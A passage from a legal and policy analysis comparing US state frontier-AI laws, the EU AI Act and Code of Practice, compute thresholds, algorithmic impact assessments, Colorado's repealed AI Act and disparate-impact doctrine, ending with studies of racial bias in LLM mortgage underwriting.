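In the state laws, the definition of catastrophic risk plays no part in deciding which models are frontier models. It determines which dangers a developer has to assess and report. The Illinois definition has six elements:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It arises from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
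3. That activity would materially contribute to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
4. The harm is very large: more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion.
5. The harm comes from a single incident.
6. The incident is one of the three feared events: expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime (murder, assault, extortion or theft), or evasion of control.

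The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, sixty unconnected murders by sixty people who had a model's help would not together count as a catastrophic risk. Unfair rejections of a million job applicants would not count either, because they involve neither physical injury nor property damage.

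The AI Act's definition of systemic risk uses fewer numbers and covers a wider range of harms. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it.

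Mass discrimination in hiring could meet the parts about fundamental rights and scale, but it is probably not specific to the most advanced models, since much simpler software can also discriminate. The first element therefore excludes most of the harms that automated-decision rules address.

### One model, two uses

Suppose the 1.08 × 10^26-operation model belongs to a large developer, and an employer with applicants in Colorado and the EU uses it to rank 200 candidates for a job. The recruiter interviews the top ten and does not open the other files.

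Under Article 22, each of the other 190 people has a good argument that the ranking was itself a decision, because the employer drew on it as strongly as the banks drew on SCHUFA's scores. Colorado's presumption also applies, because the ranking concerned individuals, the recruiter used it to screen them, and the result matched it. She reviewed nothing about those 190 people, so she could not rebut the presumption by pointing to her own review. From December 2027, the EU's high-risk rules will cover the same use. The frontier laws add no duty for this use, whose likely harm is far below a catastrophic risk.

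Another user asks the same model how to make a virus spread more easily. Nobody is making a decision about an individual, so Article 22 does not apply and there is no consequential decision under Colorado's law. Annex III does not list this use either. The frontier laws already covered the developer before either user made a request.

Yet even under those laws, the question itself triggers very little. If the answer only repeats what is in textbooks, the exclusion for public information applies. If it offers expert help that the user could not find elsewhere, it bears on whether the developer assessed the model properly before release. But in Illinois, one dangerous answer is not in itself a critical safety incident, because the relevant category requires harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk. The frontier laws apply to the afternoon's events mainly through what they required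 the developer to do beforehand.

If the model had been trained with a hundredth of the compute, the legal analysis of the morning would be the same, because the older automated-decision trigger depends on what the employer did with the ranking. But the state frontier laws would no longer apply in the afternoon, even if the smaller model gave an equally dangerous answer.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

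That last case is the main objection to compute thresholds. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* makes the argument in general terms. Lawmakers often cannot directly regulate what worries them, so they regulate a stand-in that is easier to measure. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, but it also catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. The article calls a rule misspecified when its stand-in no longer serves the rule's purpose.

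The closest precedent for the computing threshold is American export control. In 1991 the government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the government raised the threshold repeatedly, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original. By the late 1990s buyers could also link cheap unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

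Training compute may also become a less reliable measure of which models are dangerous. The article notes that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, through cheaper computing and better algorithms. As this continues, a fixed threshold will cover more models that are harmless and miss more that are dangerous. *Beyond the Threshold* illustrates the second problem with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers saved compute through clever algorithm design, and argues that moving the threshold cannot solve it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, connects the dispute to the decades-old question in computer science of whether bigger is always better.

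Companies can also keep their models just under a threshold. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how measures lose their value once people optimise for them, and the developer who stops at 55 trillion tokens is a simple example. *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, in Tech Policy Press, would return to something like the older trigger, arguing that a small system in a sensitive use may do more harm than a large model that stays in a laboratory. This is true of hiring and lending, but it is less helpful for the biology question, where the user's purpose may not be known until it is too late.

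Defenders of thresholds concede that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is still the best available first filter, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Testing for dangerous capabilities addresses the risk more directly, but someone must first decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* therefore proposes two stages, in which a compute threshold determines which models are evaluated and the results determine whether a developer may deploy them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that lawmakers need a way to update the threshold. Even *The Governance Misspecification Problem* considers a compute threshold almost certainly necessary for rules of this kind. It recommends clear statements of purpose, frequent review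 and quick amendment.

The defence is convincing for models above the threshold. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer has to do some paperwork, and an evaluation can correct the mistake. But nobody has to evaluate a dangerous model that falls below it, so the second stage never happens. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission classify smaller models. The US state laws do not address it. They have adopted only part of the two-stage design, because developers set their own capability thresholds and no regulator decides on deployment. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year from 2029 and may recommend changes to the act, but it cannot change the threshold itself.

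Lawmakers could also set different thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Illinois act kept the higher figure and has no separate threshold for biology. Its definition of a foundation model also requires generality, so a specialised biological model would probably fall outside the act however much compute its training used.

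### What remains of intended use

Intended use no longer decides which models the frontier laws cover, but developers must still state it in their transparency reports, along with any general restrictions on use. Colorado also requires developers to tell deployers about intended uses and known harmful ones, but only for uses for which they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the software. A frontier developer's duties, by contrast, are the same whatever intended use it states.

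The restrictions in a transparency report could still matter under Colorado's act. The act excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, provided that nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using it for them. The law firm Ogletree reads this as an exclusion for general-purpose language models. A frontier developer that bans hiring decisions in its terms and repeats the ban in its transparency report would have useful evidence that it has no duties under the act. The employer that ignored the ban and ranked 200 candidates probably could not rely on the exclusion, because it intended the model for hiring decisions.

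## Impact assessments

The impact assessment depends on intended use more than any of the other older tools. Its author states what a system is for, works out whom it might harm and how, and records the safeguards before anyone relies on the system. Under frontier laws, developers do something similar for models with no particular purpose.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessments began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), which required federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. Courts applied the act to private projects that needed federal money or permits, so companies have written impact assessments for about as long as governments have. Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* sorts later proposals for algorithms into three groups, modeled on NEPA, the GDPR and a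 Canadian questionnaire.

An assessment on the NEPA model is long and open-ended. The agency explains which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, and the public can comment. The E-Government Act of 2002 brought a version of this into privacy law by requiring US federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of their systems.

Article 35 of the GDPR extended the duty to companies. An organisation must carry out an assessment before any data processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights, including systematic automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about them. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to deal with them. If the risk would still be high despite these measures, it must consult the data protection authority before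 it starts. Unlike an agency under NEPA, it doesn't have to describe the options it rejected or publish anything, though official guidance recommends a public summary.

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to assess its own automated decision systems. Departments fill it in before production and again before launch. In 2020 it had around 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, on topics such as the reason for automating, the stakes of the decision and the degree of human involvement. Each answer earns points, and the total places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels require stronger safeguards, whereas most other impact assessments don't attach fixed consequences to their results.

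The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that never passed, would have required companies to assess automated systems used for critical decisions. *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) found that these assessments covered much the same features of a system as the conformity assessments in the draft EU AI Act. The final AI Act added a separate fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27. From December 2027, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance will have to complete one before using the system. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, the likely harms, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harms occur. They must then report the results to a regulator. Most private employers will not have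 this duty.

### The steps of one assessment

Colorado's 2024 law contained the most detailed American version. Suppose an employer with 400 staff buys software that scores applicants for warehouse jobs. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), its assessment would have gone roughly like this:

1. Purpose: the employer states the software's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits. Here, the software helps choose whom to interview by predicting which applicants will stay for a year.
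2. Data: it lists the kinds of data that go in (job history and distance from home) and what comes out (a score from 0 to 100). It also describes any data of its own that it used to customise the software.
3. Affected groups: it considers the groups that the act protects, including groups defined by race, age, disability and limited English.
4. Harms: it analyses foreseeable risks of discrimination. Distance from home could stand in for race if the neighbourhoods near the warehouse are mostly white.
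5. Safeguards: it records what it has done about those risks, such as removing the distance data, and how it will inform applicants and monitor the results.
6. Review: it repeats the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. After a modification it must also say whether its use has departed from what the developer intended.

All the later steps depend on the first. If the employer started using the same scores for promotions, the affected people would be its current staff, and predicting who stays for a year would be the wrong test. The developer had to supply the information the employer needed, for instance in model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits.

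The employer would have kept the assessment in its own files for at least three years after it last used the software. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public could not get one under the state's open records law. A bad result did not automatically bar the employer from using the software, although the act separately required the employer to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

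### What frontier developers write instead

Frontier laws divide the work among several documents. The frontier AI framework is closer to a manual than to an assessment, because it describes how a large developer will assess all its models. California's SB 53 requires it to cover:

- the standards and industry practices that the developer follows;
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
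- the safeguards it applies in response, and its use of outside evaluators;
- how it reviews the results before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- security for unreleased model weights, and responses to safety incidents;
- internal governance, and the risks of internal use;
- when and how it updates the framework.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

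A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for that model, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. New York and Illinois have very similar duties.

A transparency report is of little help with a model that stays inside the company, so California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule.

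The Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an assessment of a single system. A developer that has signed the safety and security chapter sends one to the Commission's AI Office by the time it places a model with systemic risk on the market, sometimes with a short extension. In the report, the developer describes the model, the risks it identified, and its tests and safeguards. The developer must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

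| Step | Colorado's 2024 assessment | US state frontier laws | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits | Intended uses, listed in the transparency report | Actual and expected uses, alongside capabilities and behaviour |
| Data | Inputs, outputs and data used to customise the system | No general requirement | High-level description of training methods and data |
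| Affected groups | Groups protected by discrimination law | None | No required breakdown by group |
| Harms | Any foreseeable discrimination | Catastrophic risk, judged by the developer's thresholds | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| Safeguards | Mitigation, notice to consumers and monitoring | Mitigation, security and incident response | Mitigation and security, with reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |
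| Review | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Framework yearly; new report for each new or substantially modified model | After important changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Reader | Attorney general, on request | The public, with redactions; a state agency for internal use | AI Office |

### Capabilities, thresholds and release

A warehouse employer assesses what could go wrong when it uses its software for one purpose, whereas a frontier developer assesses what its model can do. A model intended for tutoring therefore gets the same tests of whether it can help with biological weapons as one intended for laboratory work.

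Thresholds then narrow the question about harm. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 had crossed its framework's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards that the framework prescribed for that level. Canada's questionnaire similarly uses a score to determine safeguards, but the government wrote the scoring system, whereas frontier developers set their own thresholds.

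A threshold makes an assessment easier to complete and check, but it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The EU Code requires developers to test for four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It partly addresses the gap by also requiring them to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

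The assessment is also more closely tied to the decision to release. Under the EU Code, a developer promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. The US state laws are weaker because they let each developer's framework determine whether a bad result prevents deployment. The GDPR already went further than these state laws in one respect, because a company must consult the regulator before processing the data if a high risk remains.

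Frontier AI laws have almost entirely dropped the requirement to consult affected people. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to consult representatives of affected groups where possible, and the GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate. A developer can't consult the future victims of an engineered virus, but it could consult public health officials or hospital managers on their behalf. The state laws don't require this.

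### Ball's case against assessments for general-purpose models

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, argues that impact assessments cannot work for models like ChatGPT. Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in his newsletter, accepts that they may be sensible for a bank that trains a simple model on old loan records. Those records may reflect past discrimination, the project is expensive anyway, and a little more bureaucracy does no great harm. His objection to using them for general-purpose models has five premises:

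1. Policymakers developed the assessment for narrow systems that make one decision or a few.
2. It requires users to state a system's purpose and intended uses before they deploy it.
3. A general-purpose model has a nearly unlimited number of uses, and people discover which ones suit them by trying it.
4. Users therefore can't write the assessment without experience of the model, and can't get the experience without writing the assessment.
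5. The laws cover unintended effects on access to essential services, so this problem reaches ordinary small businesses.

In his example, a dentist asks a new model to produce invoices and automate routine paperwork. Within about 15 seconds, it designs a system that could cut paperwork time by 80%. Over the next 45 seconds, without being asked, it studies patient records and builds a pricing model that, by its own estimate, could raise revenue by 11% to 14%. The dentist has to consider whether these changes could affect the cost of care for a protected group. They probably could, so she needs an assessment, which she must begin by stating the purpose of a system whose abilities she barely knows. Using the model to write the assessment might require another assessment.

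Ball concludes that companies would centralise decisions about AI, monitor their employees' use of it and stick to outdated plans, slowing the spread of useful technology. He recommends exempting generative foundation models completely and limiting the definition of discrimination to intentional acts. An earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that a business might need a separate assessment for each use, and that most businesses are poorly equipped to test a language model for bias. It also says that a fair assessment would compare the software with the human decisions it replaces.

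The first three premises are largely right, but the fourth overstates what Colorado's law required. The duty to assess impact applied only to a system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, so using a system for invoices would not normally require an assessment. The act also exempted testing before deployment, unless it took place under real-world conditions, so the dentist could have tried the model on invented patient records without an assessment. By the time she decided to adopt the pricing model, she would have known that its purpose was to set prices from predictions about patients' needs. A reader replied beneath the essay that it would be irresponsible to change a business so much without understanding the system first.

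Colorado also exempted businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees, but only if they kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, passed on any comparable assessment from the developer, and did not train the system on their own data. The paperwork system might have met these conditions if it had needed an assessment. The pricing model probably would not have, because in Ball's example the AI model built it from the dentist's patient records.

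His point about cost is stronger for large organisations. A hospital whose staff use a chatbot for hundreds of tasks would have had to notice when one of those tasks became part of a consequential decision. The act allowed a single assessment for a comparable set of systems, but that would not have helped with very different uses of one system. His predictions about surveillance and slower adoption were never tested, because the law never took effect.

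### Whether the argument reaches developers

Ball was criticizing a group of state discrimination laws that covered both developers and users. He expressly set aside SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier bill, and his example concerns a user, a dentist. Much of his argument does not apply to frontier laws. A frontier developer tests for a few dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't need to predict every use before it starts. It can test the model for months before release, so unlike the dentist, it doesn't need permission to gain experience. The cost also falls on a few very large companies instead of hundreds of thousands of businesses.

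Two of the difficulties Ball raises remain for developers. They too may learn what a model can do only after release, when users connect it to other software or find better ways to instruct it. Ball also asks how someone without expertise can assess an expert's work, and a developer's staff face the same problem once a model's knowledge of virology or computer security exceeds their own.

His objection applies most strongly to the EU Code's open-ended search for other systemic risks. A developer that must consider possible effects on society as a whole is in a position somewhat like the dentist's, although it has far more staff and understands the model much better.

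### Selbst on knowledge and discretion

Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, worries less about companies' ability to write impact assessments than about their incentive to write good ones. He considers assessments most useful when a project's effects are uncertain, the people who could estimate those effects have little incentive to do so, and the public has no other way to learn about them. Frontier models fit all three conditions well.

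A company has power over the result of its own impact assessment because only its staff know enough to write it. They have considerable discretion over what to examine and how thoroughly. A regulator depends on their cooperation, but the company also wants to make money and avoid liability. For example, a company lawyer may prefer that nobody write down a danger that a court could later ask about.

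Selbst separates two goals of impact assessments. The first is to make designers think about harm early enough to change the design, which he expects to work mainly in companies that already feel a social obligation. The second is to create records from which courts and policymakers can learn, which can succeed even if many companies comply only partly. For example, a court hearing a discrimination case about hiring software could use an assessment to learn why the employer chose to predict sales figures instead of performance reviews, which alternatives it tested and why it rejected them.

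Frontier developers have more discretion than the companies Selbst had in mind, since they choose the thresholds and tests as well as write the summaries. They can also change these rules later. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 allows such a change if the developer publishes it with a justification. But the statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the records some value as evidence.

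Selbst's more hopeful prediction also fits frontier AI. He notes that companies in an industry tend to copy one another, so a few leaders can change the industry's norms. Frontier AI frameworks spread this way before California required large developers to have them.

### How good the assessments are

Evidence on the quality of impact assessments is thin and mostly comes from older fields. Environmental impact statements have a reputation for being long but lacking substance. US regulations allowed up to 300 pages in extraordinary cases, but Selbst cites complaints about a thousand-page statement with 28 appendices. He also cites a comparison of two federal agencies' privacy assessments of radio-frequency identification chips. The assessments differed enormously, although the technology was the same. This suggests that the agency's commitment matters more than the legal duty, but it is only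 one comparison.

Canada's questionnaire is quick to complete, but Selbst reports doubts about how often departments complete it when they should. In 2021, Canada's privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted federal rules in its use of AI.

Oduro and colleagues point out that legislators told developers to look for discriminatory effects, but no official guidance explained how to analyse them in an algorithm. This gap would lower the quality of impact assessments even at a conscientious company. Companies usually fall back on simple statistical comparisons between groups because these are easy to compute.

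Voluntary reporting on frontier models has sometimes been late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until some weeks later. California's deadline directly addresses such delays, but it does nothing to improve the contents of the reports.

### The end of Colorado's assessment duty

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on 17 May 2024 despite having reservations. Its duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Business groups objected to the cost, and legislators failed to agree on a revision at a special session in August 2025. They instead postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

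On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law denied equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The act's definition of discrimination did exclude the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity.

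Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge then barred enforcement of the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit was one of several causes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new approach to a bipartisan committee's report and to wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws and the EU's own delay.

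The 2024 law will therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) point out, and its requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes are gone. Some of the information is still required in other forms. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and known risks. Deployers must keep records for three years and give people notices and explanations. But the central step of the old assessment, analysing possible discrimination before using the software, is no longer required, so the warehouse employer could start scoring applicants without doing it.

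The new act applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending case could delay it. The October draft of the state's rules kept that date. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, but the US Chamber of Commerce wanted a binding delay of at least twelve months.

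The new act would require little of Ball's dentist. It exempts most health providers covered by the federal health privacy law from its main duties, except when they make employment decisions. If she is exempt, she could adopt the pricing model after giving patients a general notice that the practice uses advanced technologies. She would have to give them more specific information only if she used the software to decide who qualified for financial assistance. State and federal discrimination law would still apply to her prices.

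## Discrimination and differences between groups

Colorado's abandoned impact assessment largely concerned unintended discrimination. US employment law usually tests for this by first counting who applied and who succeeded, but no such count exists for a frontier model until someone uses it to choose between people.

### Treatment and impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is when an employer intentionally treats somebody worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact does not require intent. It is when an employer's rule excludes more of one group than another and the employer cannot justify the rule. In *Griggs*, the case that established the disparate impact doctrine, Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers,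 and neither had much to do with job performance.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
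3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Under burden-shifting, the burden of proof passes from the worker to the employer and then back. For example, a warehouse employer's software might mark applicants down for living far away. If this excludes Black applicants at a higher rate, the employer could answer that people who live nearby stay in the job longer. The applicants could reply that a question about transport would predict how long people stay equally well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

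Credit law had a similar "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A lender could keep a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if income demonstrably predicted creditworthiness. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about race, so investigators had to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

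### The impact ratio

Suppose hiring software selects 80 of 200 applicants in one group and 42 of 150 in another. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

80 / 200 = 40%

42 / 150 = 28%

impact ratio = 28% / 40% = 0.70

The usual benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.80, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of disparate impact. The second group would need a rate of 32%, or 48 people, to reach the benchmark, which is six more people than it has.

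The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If both groups had the same chance of selection, luck would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. With half as many applicants in each group (40 of 100 and 21 of 75), the ratio is still 0.70, but the probability rises to about 10%. If a very large employer selects 4,000 of 10,000 applicants in one group and 3,400 of 10,000 in another, its ratio of 0.85 passes, although the gap is almost certainly not due to luck. The guidelines therefore let agencies pursue smaller gaps that are statistically significant and disregard larger ones that are based on only a few people.

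A ratio of 0.70 helps the worker with the first step but does not prove unlawful discrimination. The worker must still tie the gap to a particular practice, and the employer may be able to justify that practice. An employer with a ratio above 0.80 can still be liable, because rejecting even one woman for being a woman is disparate treatment, whatever the totals.

### The federal retreat since 2025

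In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stopped using it to supervise lenders and then rewrote Regulation B. Since 21 July 2026 the regulation has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not recognise the effects test for disparate impact, though disparate treatment remains illegal. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* quotes the bureau's reason, which is that its earlier view was "not the best interpretation of ECOA".

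Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unchanged. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will most affect credit cards, car finance and personal loans. A bank that scores personal loan applications, like the one in the earlier example, is therefore free of most of its former federal legal risk. Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, told Bloomberg Government that the rule invites big companies to discriminate, but that courts may well reject it. Courts can do so because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

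Employment law is harder for agencies to change, because disparate impact is in the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts, reinterpreted the statute on 9 June 2026. It argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so fear of liability pushes employers to choose people by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this violated Title VII.

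The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Its reading would make all three steps of the test harder for workers. They would have to present facts at the outset showing that the practice itself caused the gap. The employer would only have to show that the practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Any alternative would have to work equally well, including on cost. Most hiring software would probably pass this version of the test, because its developers look for patterns that predict some measure of success at work, so an employer can nearly always point to a plausible link with the job.

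Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote alone, and that it ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the 1964 act still covers software that scores résumés, because the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Workers can still bring such claims in court themselves, but they can expect little help from the federal government.

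Other agencies have followed the Justice Department. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) deleted references to the 1978 guidelines from the federal hiring rules, and the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The Labor Department rescinded its rules for federal contractors, which had included the guidelines, effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor.

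The EEOC's own copy of the guidelines has lasted longer. The agency planned to rescind it in November 2026, effective January 2027, Ogletree reports, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal under review at the White House. The EEOC had apparently not published a final rescission by early December. The White House's regulatory office renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional (DirectEmployers, 2026), so for now employers must still keep the data for a calculation that federal agencies no longer want to use.

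### Discrimination in the EU Code of Practice

US state frontier AI laws do not include discrimination in their definitions of catastrophic risk. Illinois addresses it in a separate law on how AI is used. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers.

The EU came closer to including discrimination in its rules for models. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and its preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The first draft of the Code of Practice, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The second draft, a month later, separated the main systemic risks from additional ones for developers to consider, and put risks to fundamental rights in the additional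 group.

By the third draft of the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice, in March 2025, discrimination was on a list of optional risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that developers had to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess it further only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities, which ordinary bias rarely is.

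The drafters maintained that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Supporters also argued that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled the safety frameworks they already used. Civil society groups replied in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) that only one of the frameworks the drafters had cited seriously tried to address human rights. Companies had written those frameworks with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in mind, so a Code modelled on them would probably omit discrimination.

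CDT also disputed the premise that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence that making models larger does not eliminate bias, but weaker evidence that discrimination is specific to the most advanced models, which the AI Act's definition requires.

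The final Code, of July 2025, restored part of what the third draft had removed. Risks to fundamental rights are one of five types that developers must consider when they look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, and the Code gives non-discrimination as an example. It also lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk. But a developer can end its analysis of discrimination by concluding that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code sets no impact ratio or other benchmark for differences between groups.

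### A model without a selection rate

An impact-ratio benchmark for general-purpose models would be hard to write. Calculating the ratio requires a pool of applicants, a favourable outcome and a record of who got it. A general-purpose model has none of these until someone gives it a task, and they differ from task to task.

A developer that publishes only combined results across tasks can hide gaps between groups within each task. Suppose two employers use the same model, and each receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. At the first, the model selects 40 men and 28 women. At the second, for a different job, it selects 28 men and 40 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.70, but across both employers the model selects 68 men and 68 women, which gives a ratio of 1.0.

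Many uses also have no favourable outcome to count. When a model tutors two pupils, it doesn't select or reject either of them, but it may give one of them worse explanations. Developers can still test for stereotypes. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA, a widely used test, describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using it. The description doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. Developers can use the scores to compare models, but not to work out how many older applicants a particular employer would turn away.

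### Experiments with mortgages and résumés

Once researchers give models a fixed task, they can measure differences between groups again. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) used real US mortgage applications from 2022, varying only the applicant's race and credit score to produce 6,000 test applications. The researchers asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. In the main results, white applicants were 8.5% more likely to be approved.

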